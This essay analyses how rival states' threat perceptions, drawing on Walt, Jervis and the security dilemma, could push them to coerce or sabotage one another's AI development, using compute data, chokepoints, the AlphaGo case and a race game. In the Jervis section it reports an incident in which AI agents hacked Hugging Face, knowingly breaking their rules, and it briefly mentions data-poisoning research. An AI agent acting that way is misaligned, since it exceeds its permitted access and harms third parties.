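# How rival states' threat perceptions could lead to coercion or sabotage of AI development

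## What the question is, and what AI development depends on

States now compete over artificial intelligence, above all the United States and China. Many officials on both sides regard the most capable AI systems as a source of military and economic strength, and a government that sees a rival gaining that strength may try to slow it down. It can withhold chips and other supplies, break into computer networks, secretly damage equipment, or bomb the buildings where AI is developed. Scholars of international relations have long studied why states obstruct or attack one another's armies and nuclear programmes. AI is a more unusual target because private companies develop most of it and sell it to the public.

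The largest AI data centre in operation, measured by electrical capacity, is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its eighteen buildings hold chips that Amazon owns and that Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, uses. *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, an entry in a database that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements, puts the site's cost so far at $39.3 billion. Attacking the site would risk war with the United States, and refusing to sell it parts would cost the refusing country's own firms money. Why would a government do either in peacetime to what is, on paper, a commercial computing project?

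In theory, rivalry between states could lead to coercion or sabotage through several steps, any of which can fail to happen. The first is *threat perception*, a government's judgement that another state has, or will have, the ability and the will to harm it. This judgement can drive policy even if it is mistaken. The second is mutual fear. Measures one state takes for its own safety can make others less safe and prompt them to respond, which then alarms the first state. Theorists call this the *security dilemma*, and it can arise even when neither side intends aggression.

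A government that thinks it will be weaker in five years has a reason to act now. The rising state could promise not to exploit its strength later, but it has no way to bind itself to that promise. Because of this *commitment problem*, the bargain fails even if both sides would prefer it to a fight. Losing influence over neighbouring states can deepen the declining government's sense of decline. The government then chooses how to interfere, and the result may be far from what it wanted.

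### Threats and attacks

*Coercion* is the use of threats or limited harm to make another state change what it does. *Sabotage* here means deliberately damaging or disrupting a rival's AI development, usually in secret. That secrecy makes sabotage an awkward tool of coercion, because a government can give in to a demand only if it knows who is making it and what would make the harm stop. A saboteur who only wants to cause damage doesn't need to reveal either.

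*Deterrence* means using threats to prevent an act, such as threatening to damage a rival's data centres if it starts training a particular model. *Compellence*, a word that the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, means using threats or mounting pressure to force an act, such as shutting down training that has already begun. Compellence is generally harder because a government that yields to it has to back down publicly and trust that no further demands will follow. A government that heeds a deterrent threat can carry on as before and claim that it never planned anything else. The two are hard to tell apart in AI because developers do not stop work between one model and the next, so a threat intended as deterrence may look to the other side like an order to halt.

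Attacks also differ in how soon the attacker expects the threat. A *pre-emptive attack* responds to a strike that seems imminent, as when a state bombs an airfield because it believes the aircraft there will raid it tomorrow. A *preventive attack* is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger later. A state might bomb an aircraft factory, for example, because the finished fleet would be too strong for it in ten years. Governments find pre-emption much easier to justify as self-defence. Almost any attack on AI development would be preventive, since training a model is not itself preparation for an imminent strike.

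*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and *superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Some strategists think that the first state to hold such a system could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. To a government that believed this, and believed that its rival was weeks away, prevention would feel as urgent as pre-emption because little time would seem left to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a world in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. This scenario resembles *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter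 bids for AI dominance with such threats.

### Why governments take AI seriously in 2026

Defence ministries have reason to pay attention to AI even if the talk of superintelligence is wrong. The newest systems are agents that pursue complex goals with some autonomy and write their own code as they work, and armed forces are racing to adopt them. Barnett and Scher note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind explicitly aim to build systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks. The leading Chinese models now compete closely with the American ones, according to a Stanford report cited in the South China Morning Post's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Investment in AI data centres, hardware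 and networking came to 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. Given these facts, officials in Washington can fear that China has caught up with far fewer chips, while officials in Beijing can fear that the American chips have yet to show their full effect.

### The inputs

Frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, depends on things that an outsider can withhold, break or steal. The most important is *compute*, the processing power that advanced chips in data centres supply for training and running models. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) treats compute as a national resource, much as earlier analysts treated air power. Timothy Clancy works at a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security research, and Asmeret Naugle works at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear weapons programme.

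Clancy and Naugle calculate computing power from the server cabinet up. A cabinet holds four servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. One chip performs about 4 petaFLOPS, or four quadrillion arithmetic operations a second, so a cabinet's 32 chips perform about 128 petaFLOPS. Adding up the cabinets in each data centre, and then the data centres in a country, gives a national total in zettaFLOPS (one zettaFLOPS is a million petaFLOPS). For New Carlisle, they used an Epoch AI estimate of computing power equal to 471,566 H100s. At 4 petaFLOPS each, that is 1.89 zettaFLOPS, in roughly 14,700 cabinets.

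They put the New Carlisle site's electricity draw at 751 megawatts (MW), and that of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, at 295 MW. Both figures were out of date within months. New Carlisle's computing hardware alone had a capacity of 626 MW in December 2025 and 1,037 MW in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that Abilene's had reached about 824 MW by November, and notes that the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI warns that one in five of its power estimates may be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

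The water figure is more doubtful. Clancy and Naugle list 458,110 litres for New Carlisle without a unit of time, and Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, a press report on the paper, repeats the number in rounded form. The number is 751 MW multiplied by an average of 0.61 litres per kilowatt-hour for AI data centres, so the unit is litres per hour. But according to Epoch AI, New Carlisle relies on direct air cooling, so it probably uses much less water, and an adversary who cut off the supply might achieve little. Clancy and Naugle also seem to count cooling and other overheads twice in their electricity estimate. They add 14% for these to the 751 MW, which seems to include them already (626 MW times Epoch AI's usual allowance of 1.2 for Amazon).

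Their account of how states compete does not depend on these numbers. In it, AI development has five main inputs: chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers. When demand for one outruns supply, the shortage prompts investment, but new capacity takes time to arrive, and the delay differs by input. A country with plenty of chips can stall because it lacks the electricity to run them. These limits slow growth unless the country can draw on foreign supplies. A state can therefore invest to raise its own limit on any input, while a rival can try to lower it through drone attacks, cyberattacks, trade restrictions or stirring up local anger at data centres.

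Clancy and Naugle also propose measuring dependence by the share of a country's total compute that the country itself controls. A state with a low share is like an air force whose jets only a foreign supplier can build. Their model is still a causal diagram with no simulation, and it assumes that AI becomes an instrument of national power over which states compete. It can help show where a government might apply pressure, but not whether any government wants to.

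Skilled people are the hardest input to count. Clancy and Naugle describe the workforce as a pyramid. A few designers of frontier models are at the top, some of whom are paid hundreds of millions of dollars, and a far larger group below them maintains the data centres and puts the models to use. Job advertisements, publications and conference attendance give only a rough idea of how many skilled people a country has. A country can train more, slowly and at high cost, or hire them from abroad.

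Training produces a file containing a long list of numbers, the model's *weights*. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on other chips without paying for the training. A rival that steals the weights therefore gains the model, which bombing would not achieve, but the owner still has it too. Barnett and Scher treat securing the weights, and the secret methods used to produce them, as problems separate from controlling chips. A rival could also interfere less visibly by tampering with training data. Help Net Security mentions research in which the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stayed nearly constant, however large the training set.

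### Who holds them

A *chokepoint* is a supply that few producers control, so withholding it hurts the buyer. AI's clearest chokepoint is in Taiwan. The chipmaker TSMC produces over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to the German broadcaster DW. Its share of all contract chipmaking reached 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news service Focus Taiwan. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* reports that TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity between late 2024 and the end of 2025, yet Nvidia alone has reportedly reserved over 60% of it for 2025 and 2026.

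The United States has most of the world's finished AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Google alone owned about a quarter. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) finds that 67% of identified AI data-centre capacity was in the United States in 2024, or 9.2 of 13.8 gigawatts. It projects a US share of 73% in 2030, with about a third of the American total in Texas.

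However, owners and users are often different companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. The big cloud companies also offer access to both developers' models. Damage to an Amazon building could therefore hurt Anthropic, though perhaps less than the size of New Carlisle suggests, because that site is part of an Amazon project that spans three states (Albergotti, 2025, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*).

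Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing time rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's large sites, which is in Inner Mongolia and runs on Huawei's own chips. It has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and an electrical capacity of 170 MW. That is about two-thirds more electricity per unit of computing than at New Carlisle, so weaker chips make China's power supply matter more.

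Huawei's tightest limit at present is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's usable high-bandwidth memory at 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and expects that ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. Outsiders can easily misjudge China's total computing power. The South China Morning Post explained that one figure, 1,882 exaflops, is based on simpler calculations than those used in the main international ranking of supercomputers, and that it would shrink to between 120 and 230 exaflops on the ranking's stricter standard.

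The Gulf states host data centres more than they have an AI industry of their own. Amazon runs data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a $30 billion Stargate project is also located there. Clancy and Naugle cite both as evidence of exposure to attack, since Iran struck two of the Amazon sites in March 2026 and later threatened Stargate. American computing capacity in the Gulf is much closer to an attacker such as Iran than capacity in Indiana is.

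Russia wants to lead in AI but lacks the means. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". *Invading Ukraine has upended Russia's A.I. ambitions* (Vanian, 2022) contrasts that remark with the sanctions that followed the invasion, which bar Russian companies from buying the leading chips. Grey-market server imports fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*, and utilities around Moscow refuse to connect new data centres to the grid.

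China and Hong Kong's share of Russia's imports of graphics chips and other advanced parts has risen from about 22% in 2021 to 92%, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis carried in To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. Russia has also lost talent. Nebius, a company set up by the founder of the Russian search firm Yandex, sells AI computing power to Microsoft from the Netherlands (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A state in Russia's position has little prospect of winning an AI race and few large data centres that a rival could hit in retaliation.

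## How a government comes to see a rival's AI programme as a threat

Power alone does not decide which states other governments fear. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%. The Americans also had the stronger navy and air force and a clear lead in atomic weapons. Most of Western Europe still allied with Washington, although governments that feared the strongest state most would have turned to Moscow. Stephen Walt (1988) argues in *Testing theories of alliance formation* that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, even when another is stronger.

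### Four sources of threat

In Walt's account, a threat depends on a state's overall power, its geographic proximity, its offensive capability and its perceived intentions. If two states are equally powerful, the one that seems more aggressive will provoke more resistance. Walt tested this on the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. In late 1946, for example, Iran's leaders expelled a pro-Soviet party from the cabinet and set out to retake the province of Azerbaijan from rebels, although the United States had promised them little. The Soviet Union was next door, and its troops had stayed in Iran after the British and Americans left. Walt's theory is about alliances, so it is a better guide to what alarms a government than to what it then does.

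In terms of overall power, China has more reason to worry about American AI than the United States has to worry about Chinese AI, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Proximity matters less than it did for armies, because a cyberattack can come from any distance. It still matters for Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips and lies just off the Chinese coast. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

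AI causes the most trouble when governments assess a rival's offensive capability. Analysts can count aircraft and missiles but have no comparable unit for AI, and Rendall and his co-authors describe current tests of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can look at the same model and reach opposite conclusions about the balance of power. The worst fear, held by some strategists, is that advanced AI could remove an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, either by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by running a missile defence that lets nothing through.

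The political scientist James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks AI is very unlikely to make a successful disarming strike possible. A defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks, and an attacker cannot rehearse the strike in the real world. His argument seems strong for a state with a large and varied arsenal. But defence planners have a reason to take the danger seriously even if they think Fearon is probably right, because wrongly dismissing it would lose them the deterrent, whereas wrongly believing in it would only waste money.

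A government usually judges a rival's intentions from its military doctrine, its deployments and what its leaders say. For AI, it can also look at what companies say, though they may be trying to attract investors or hold off regulators. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He has no authority over American foreign policy, but an official in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether he was describing it, particularly as the Pentagon had by then given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million.

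Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, separate three claims that a rival of the United States might doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that Washington would use it to destroy another state's independence. Suppose a Chinese official gives each claim even odds, assuming that the ones before it hold. The chance that all three hold is then 0.125 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If a run of impressive American models raises the odds of the second claim from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance that all three hold rises to 0.225. The numbers are invented, but they show how a product launch could make a state look more dangerous without any new evidence about its intentions.

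### How governments misread each other

As Walt's word "perceived" implies, governments can misjudge their rivals, and they tend to do so in particular ways. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Robert Jervis used psychology experiments and diplomatic history to identify mistakes that decision-makers tend to make. According to the summary on adambrown.info, his eighth hypothesis is that they tend to see other states as more hostile than those states are, and his ninth is that they assume other states' behaviour is more centralised and coordinated than it is. In his later book on the subject, according to the study notes in the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, Jervis adds that governments overestimate how central they are to other states' policies.

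These habits reinforce one another. Officials who see a rival as a single actor will read a general's speech, a company's press release and a new export rule as parts of one plan. If they also assume the plan is mainly about their own country, an intent to harm it will seem the simplest explanation for each part.

One of Jervis's cases fits AI closely. In the late 1880s Germany and the United States were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were following orders and that the other side's actions were official policy, so both grew more suspicious. AI companies and AI systems could likewise provoke a rival state without orders from their government. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case of AI systems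 knowingly breaking the rules set for them. If the agents had hacked a Chinese ministry instead, officials there would have had little reason to believe that no American had ordered it.

People also misread messages because sender and receiver have different concerns. Shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Washington warned the commander there, General Short, to expect "hostile action". Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short was preoccupied with saboteurs and thought the warning was about them. The word "superintelligence" can be misread in the same way. A company may use it to tell investors that its products will be very good, while a foreign defence ministry takes it to mean a plan for world domination.

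Past shocks also shape how leaders see a rival. For at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, most European statesmen thought that Bismarck was planning further aggression, when his main aim was to keep what Germany had. Jervis also argues that leaders often apply a historical analogy before they have studied the situation. When Truman heard that North Korea had invaded the South, he thought first of Japan's invasion of Manchuria. The usual analogies for AI are the atomic bomb and Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. In both, the country that comes second is in danger, so a leader who starts with either analogy has already partly accepted that there is a race.

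People whose job is to look for threats find more of them. In one experiment that Jervis describes, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Jervis adds that this doesn't make the advanced students wrong, but habitually suspicious people do tend to overestimate hostility. Before the First World War, he writes, the permanent officials of the British Foreign Office overestimated German aggressiveness. Neville Chamberlain, who was less suspicious, later underestimated Hitler's. Jervis's hypotheses therefore cannot show whether a particular fear of a rival's AI is mistaken.

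A government may exaggerate a rival's hostility while underrating its technology. According to Jervis, a misperception is hardest to correct when the observer has no concept for what he is seeing, and no government has ever dealt with a machine more intelligent than its own officials. Rendall and his co-authors expect policymakers to dismiss the idea of such a machine as science fiction until they have concrete evidence.

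### AlphaGo

The best-documented case of an AI system changing how an army saw its rival began in 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. More than 280 million people in China watched live, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), while the match meant far less to Western audiences. When AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie the following year, Chinese censors banned websites from streaming the match.

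China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) usually draws lessons from other countries' wars, but *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) reported that its thinking on AI had been shaped by a game, the AlphaGo program's Go match against a human champion. Senior officers held seminars on the match, and PLA strategists took it as proof that a machine could plan and weigh options well enough for command in war. Some of them expected battles to become so fast that human decisions would be a handicap. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) recounts that the PLA also concluded from AlphaGo, and from AI's success at poker, that it could use AI in wargames.

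Wenquan Xiao's doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), used a dataset of over 11,000 Chinese military publications to measure AlphaGo's effect on the PLA's writing about military AI. Because that writing might have grown anyway, Xiao used the synthetic control method, which combines series that the event did not affect into an artificial comparison. The series are weighted so that the combination closely tracks the real series before the event, and any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Xiao found that AlphaGo led to a significant increase in the PLA's publications on military AI.

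A rise in publications shows attention but not necessarily fear, and an officer who wants money for AI research has good reason to write about an American lead. Xiao's reading of the texts is better evidence of threat perception. Chinese military researchers repeatedly connected DeepMind's abilities with the power of the American state and, in a passage that Patell and Guest quote, "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

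The PLA's researchers treated the success of DeepMind's Go program as a measure of what the US government could do, although DeepMind was a London laboratory owned by Google, an American company. Their interpretation closely matches Jervis's ninth hypothesis, that actors tend to see others' behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is. Google made its own decisions about working with the US government, and in 2018 it decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested.

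Still, the Chinese reading had some basis. A state can buy what its companies make or compel them to hand it over, and the later Pentagon contracts suggest that the PLA's writers were more premature than wrong. If they erred, it was in assuming that the companies and the state were already closely linked.

Americans make the same assumption about China. *Red Lines* (2026), an assessment of the risks Chinese AI poses to US national security, asserts that the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". This claim has more evidence to support it than the Chinese view of DeepMind did. Chinese law broadly requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, and *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines how the PLA draws on civilian AI.

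DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose model unsettled American markets in January 2025, began as a side project of a hedge fund. According to War on the Rocks, it at first refused state money because it wanted to protect its global ambitions from Beijing. It has since entered talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by a state-backed fund and has adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips. War on the Rocks says DeepSeek turned to state-backed investors mainly because of a shortage of compute. If so, American limits on chip sales, which add to that shortage, have helped push DeepSeek towards the Chinese state, which Washington already suspected it of serving.

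### What Washington appears to believe

A government's public statements are poor evidence of what it believes, because every one is made with an audience in mind. Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence, and so is what officials write for one another, especially about their own side's weaknesses. The best evidence is in archives that will stay closed for decades.

American public statements leave little doubt that the United States wants to win a race for AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The Trump administration has since said it is determined to remove regulatory barriers to winning the AI race. Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

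But Trump was arguing against AI regulation at the time, and the claim that China will win is a convenient argument against almost any rule. Government spending also suggests less concern than the speeches do. A government convinced that the first AGI would decide the world's future would presumably want to build it, or at least control it, yet the Pentagon's AI contracts are tiny compared with the cost of the New Carlisle data centre alone.

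Export controls on chips are stronger evidence of real concern, since they cost American firms sales. But they don't prove that officials believe in superintelligence, because an official who worried only about better Chinese drones and codebreaking would also want the controls.

The reaction to DeepSeek shows how unstable these perceptions can be. Policymakers and business commentators called it a Sputnik moment, a label some had already given to AlphaGo in China. According to American Affairs, they overstated DeepSeek's technical advances, and too many American observers had previously thought China incapable of AI breakthroughs. Overrating China caused so much alarm in Washington only because Washington had underrated it before.

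### What Beijing appears to believe

The case that China is pursuing AGI rests mostly on official plans. Johnson (2025) calls AGI a top-priority project within the Communist Party's technology planning. At a Politburo meeting in 2018, Xi Jinping presented AI breakthroughs as a lever of national power. Beijing and several provinces began supporting AGI in local programmes from 2020, and the State Council's "AI+" plan set targets linked to AGI in August 2025. RAND (2026) finds that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) regards AI as central to "intelligentization", its term for building AI into operations and strategy. The PLA aims to match or surpass the American armed forces by mid-century.

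None of this amounts to a sprint for superintelligence. A mid-century target is much later than the deadlines that American developers discuss. The Chinese term translated as AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean simply general-purpose AI, so a local plan to promote it may only be about useful chatbots. Johnson himself describes breakthroughs at the frontier and the spread of AI through the ordinary economy as inseparable aims.

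AlphaGo may have alarmed China's generals, but the national AI plan that China issued a year later, in 2017, looked like industrial policy. The Carnegie Endowment finds that China's leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. Their model was 5G, where state support had helped Huawei and ZTE succeed.

Some influential Chinese commentators openly recommend a different contest. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University, urges China to seize markets in the countries between the two powers as cheaply as possible, and at a loss if necessary. Di often meets officials from the planning and foreign ministries, so his essay gives some indication of the advice they hear, though not of what they decide.

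State media are a weaker guide to China's intentions. Defense One (2025) describes how some outlets promoted DeepSeek as proof of China's leadership in global technological cooperation, while others celebrated the model's potential military uses. Foreign readers can find evidence of a peaceful China or a dangerous one, depending on which articles they read.

Articles by Chinese defence experts about their own military's problems are probably more candid. The experts have little to gain from inventing weaknesses, although they may exaggerate them to win funds. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 such articles, published in Chinese-language journals from 2020 to 2022. An army preoccupied with its own shortcomings can still feel threatened, perhaps more so, but it is less likely to think it's about to win a race.

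Rendall and his co-authors conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That seems right on the public evidence, but it could change without outsiders noticing. China has fewer chips than the United States, so it would gain from hiding a concentrated effort, and outsiders already struggle to estimate its total computing power. An American official can therefore accept the evidence that China is not racing and still worry that it is out of date.

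### What Moscow appears to believe

There is much less evidence about Russia. Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI would rule the world is still the most famous statement on AI by any head of state. His later statements are more defensive. At an AI conference in Moscow in November 2023, he called a foreign monopoly in AI unacceptable and dangerous, and complained that Western systems ignored or erased Russian culture.

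Such statements express a fear that Russians will depend on foreign models, trained on foreign texts, that a foreign government could switch off or slant. This fear fits Russia's position as a buyer of other countries' chips. It also serves Putin at home, where "sovereignty" justifies control over what people read. Neither the fear nor its domestic use requires him to believe in superintelligence. But a government that already expects others to run the leading models may be quick to see a new American advance as another way to dominate it.

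### Is there a race at all?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, considers the race to superintelligence largely a story told by interested parties. He called it "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2026 book chapter. AI companies can invoke China to ask for lighter regulation, cheap electricity and government contracts, and defence officials can do the same to ask for larger budgets.

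*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania research centre Perry World House, criticises the scenarios that circulate among AI researchers. It calls one of the best known, *AI 2027*, "speculative science fiction". In that scenario, American developers continue their work despite signs of danger because they think they will otherwise lose to China.

A claim made by an interested party can still be true. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned about race rhetoric but accepted that it reflected real changes, including China's announced goal of global leadership in AI. Much of the dispute arises because people use "race" for several kinds of competition. Companies are clearly racing one another for customers and researchers, and armed forces are racing to adopt AI. The evidence that the American and Chinese governments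 are both racing towards superintelligence is weak, particularly on the Chinese side. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is well supported when applied to governments, but much less so if it is extended to everything that people call the AI race.

The story of an AI race could lead to conflict even if it is false. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever the technology can really do. A government that thought its rival was about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike could attack to prevent it, even if such a strike were technically impossible. Patell and Guest reason similarly about perceived American capability. In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh listed a higher risk of conflict among the possible effects of the race narrative itself. Sceptics and their critics therefore agree that talk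 of a race could lead to conflict, but disagree about whether there is a race.

More drastic actions against a rival require more alarming beliefs about its AI programme. Most defence ministries already fear better missiles and more capable hackers, and that can be enough for a government to restrict chip sales. To bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres, a government would have to believe that the rival was close to an irreversible advantage. Rendall and his co-authors see some safety in the fact that many officials do not take superintelligence seriously enough to go to war over it.

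That safety may not last, and experts disagree about whether faster AI development would reduce the danger. Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments then know least about each other's capabilities. She argues that faster and more open development could shorten it. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and states cut corners, and that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel compelled to strike first. Kreps's remedy also requires openness, but governments that believe they are in a race have good reasons to hide their progress.

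Events sometimes correct a misperception. Walt notes that the slow response to Nazi Germany ended once Hitler's actions had removed any doubt about his aims. A government that has overestimated the threat from a rival's AI will find it harder to discover its mistake, because a rival that hasn't attacked may be harmless or may be waiting until its systems are ready.

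## Why steps taken for safety alarm the other side

If the United States ordered its AI companies to keep their research secret and disconnect their best models from outside networks, its aim might be only to stop foreign spies from copying the models' weights. But officials in Beijing would then know less about the companies' work, and they might reason that a country preparing a bid for superintelligence would give the same order. If China sped up its own programme in response, officials in Washington would conclude that they had been right to worry.

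The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. It persists because states have no higher government to protect them from one another. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) treats it as the rational basis of Jervis's *spiral model*, in which states that want only security end up competing.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that the problem is more severe in some periods than in others, depending on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A peaceful state is in most danger when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look alike. It then has to buy the weapons an aggressor would buy, and it has a reason to use them first. If defence has the advantage, two nervous states can both make themselves fairly safe without knowing each other's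 intentions. If the preparations look different, what a state builds shows whether it is peaceful or aggressive.

### Does attack have the advantage?

Jervis divided the balance between offence and defence into two questions: how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether it is better, with existing forces, to strike first or to wait. Expensive defence encourages arms races, and an advantage in striking first makes crises dangerous.

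AI developers are in a weak position because stealing a model's weights is far cheaper than training the model, and a missile costs a tiny fraction of the large, fixed data centre it can destroy. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, cites RAND research that found the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers. Katzke and Futerman add in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that strict security would probably mean concentrating the work in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage.

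However, a state that steals a model still needs chips to use it. Brundage expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by how much compute they have for adapting and running models. A developer can also spread its work over several sites, though this makes the work somewhat less efficient.

Nuclear weapons favour the defender more strongly. Jervis treated the ability to retaliate as a kind of defence because it protects a nuclear power by deterring attack. Fearon argues that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence could overturn this only if it undermined nuclear deterrents and brought an extremely rapid leap in military power, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual gain.

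Nobody knows whether superintelligence would meet either condition. Attackers currently have the advantage in stealing AI, but defenders have the advantage where national survival is at stake, which matters much more. A government deciding whether to race has to guess whether that defensive advantage will last.

### Telling defence from offence

AI's position on Jervis's other variable is clearer. A nuclear programme needs visible facilities that serve few other purposes, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical and that both are integrated into the wider economy. To check what a rival was doing, inspectors would have to look deep into its military and commercial secrets.

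Under any agreement, inspectors must see enough to know that a state is keeping its word, but what they see may also help their own government attack that state. The more uses a technology has, the harder it is for the state to prove compliance without revealing other information.

Katzke and Futerman believe that a superintelligence project would be an exception. It would need the largest data centres, filled with chips that outsiders could identify, and nothing else in the economy would depend on it until it succeeded. They suggest keeping its training computers separate from those that run military AI, so that inspecting one set would not expose the other.

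Katzke and Futerman's argument is hard to reconcile with the data centres of 2026, because the largest are commercial. A satellite photograph of the New Carlisle data centre cannot show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a far more capable model. Brundage doubts that outside signals alone will distinguish civilian from military computing, though he has some hope for checks built into hardware and software. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers learned to train across scattered sites or with much less compute. Rival states therefore struggle to tell what an AI data centre is being used for, and better inspection technology is the main thing that could change that.

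Some Americans want a large lead over China so that developers can slow down and take care when the most dangerous systems are near. Katzke and Futerman point out that such a lead would give China a reason to attack. China might hold off if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close for the Americans to spare any time for safety. Good security presents a similar problem, because if China can't keep up by stealing American technology, it may turn to force.

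### A two-player example

A simple game shows how fear can change states' behaviour without changing their intentions. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
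| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. But a state that holds back while its rival races gets nothing, so its choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to its rival holding back.

- Holding back is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*), or 4*p*.
- Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*.

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, or when *p* is above 2/3. A state that thinks its rival will probably hold back, but puts the chance at only 60%, will therefore race.

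Now suppose that new AI models convince both governments that falling behind would be ruinous, so the payoff for the state left behind drops from 0 to −4. Holding back is now worth 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 4. This exceeds the value of racing, 2 + *p*, only when *p* is above 6/7, or about 86%. Two governments that each put the chance of the other's restraint at 75% would have held back before but will race now. Each then gets 2 instead of the 4 it could have had, though both still prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome.

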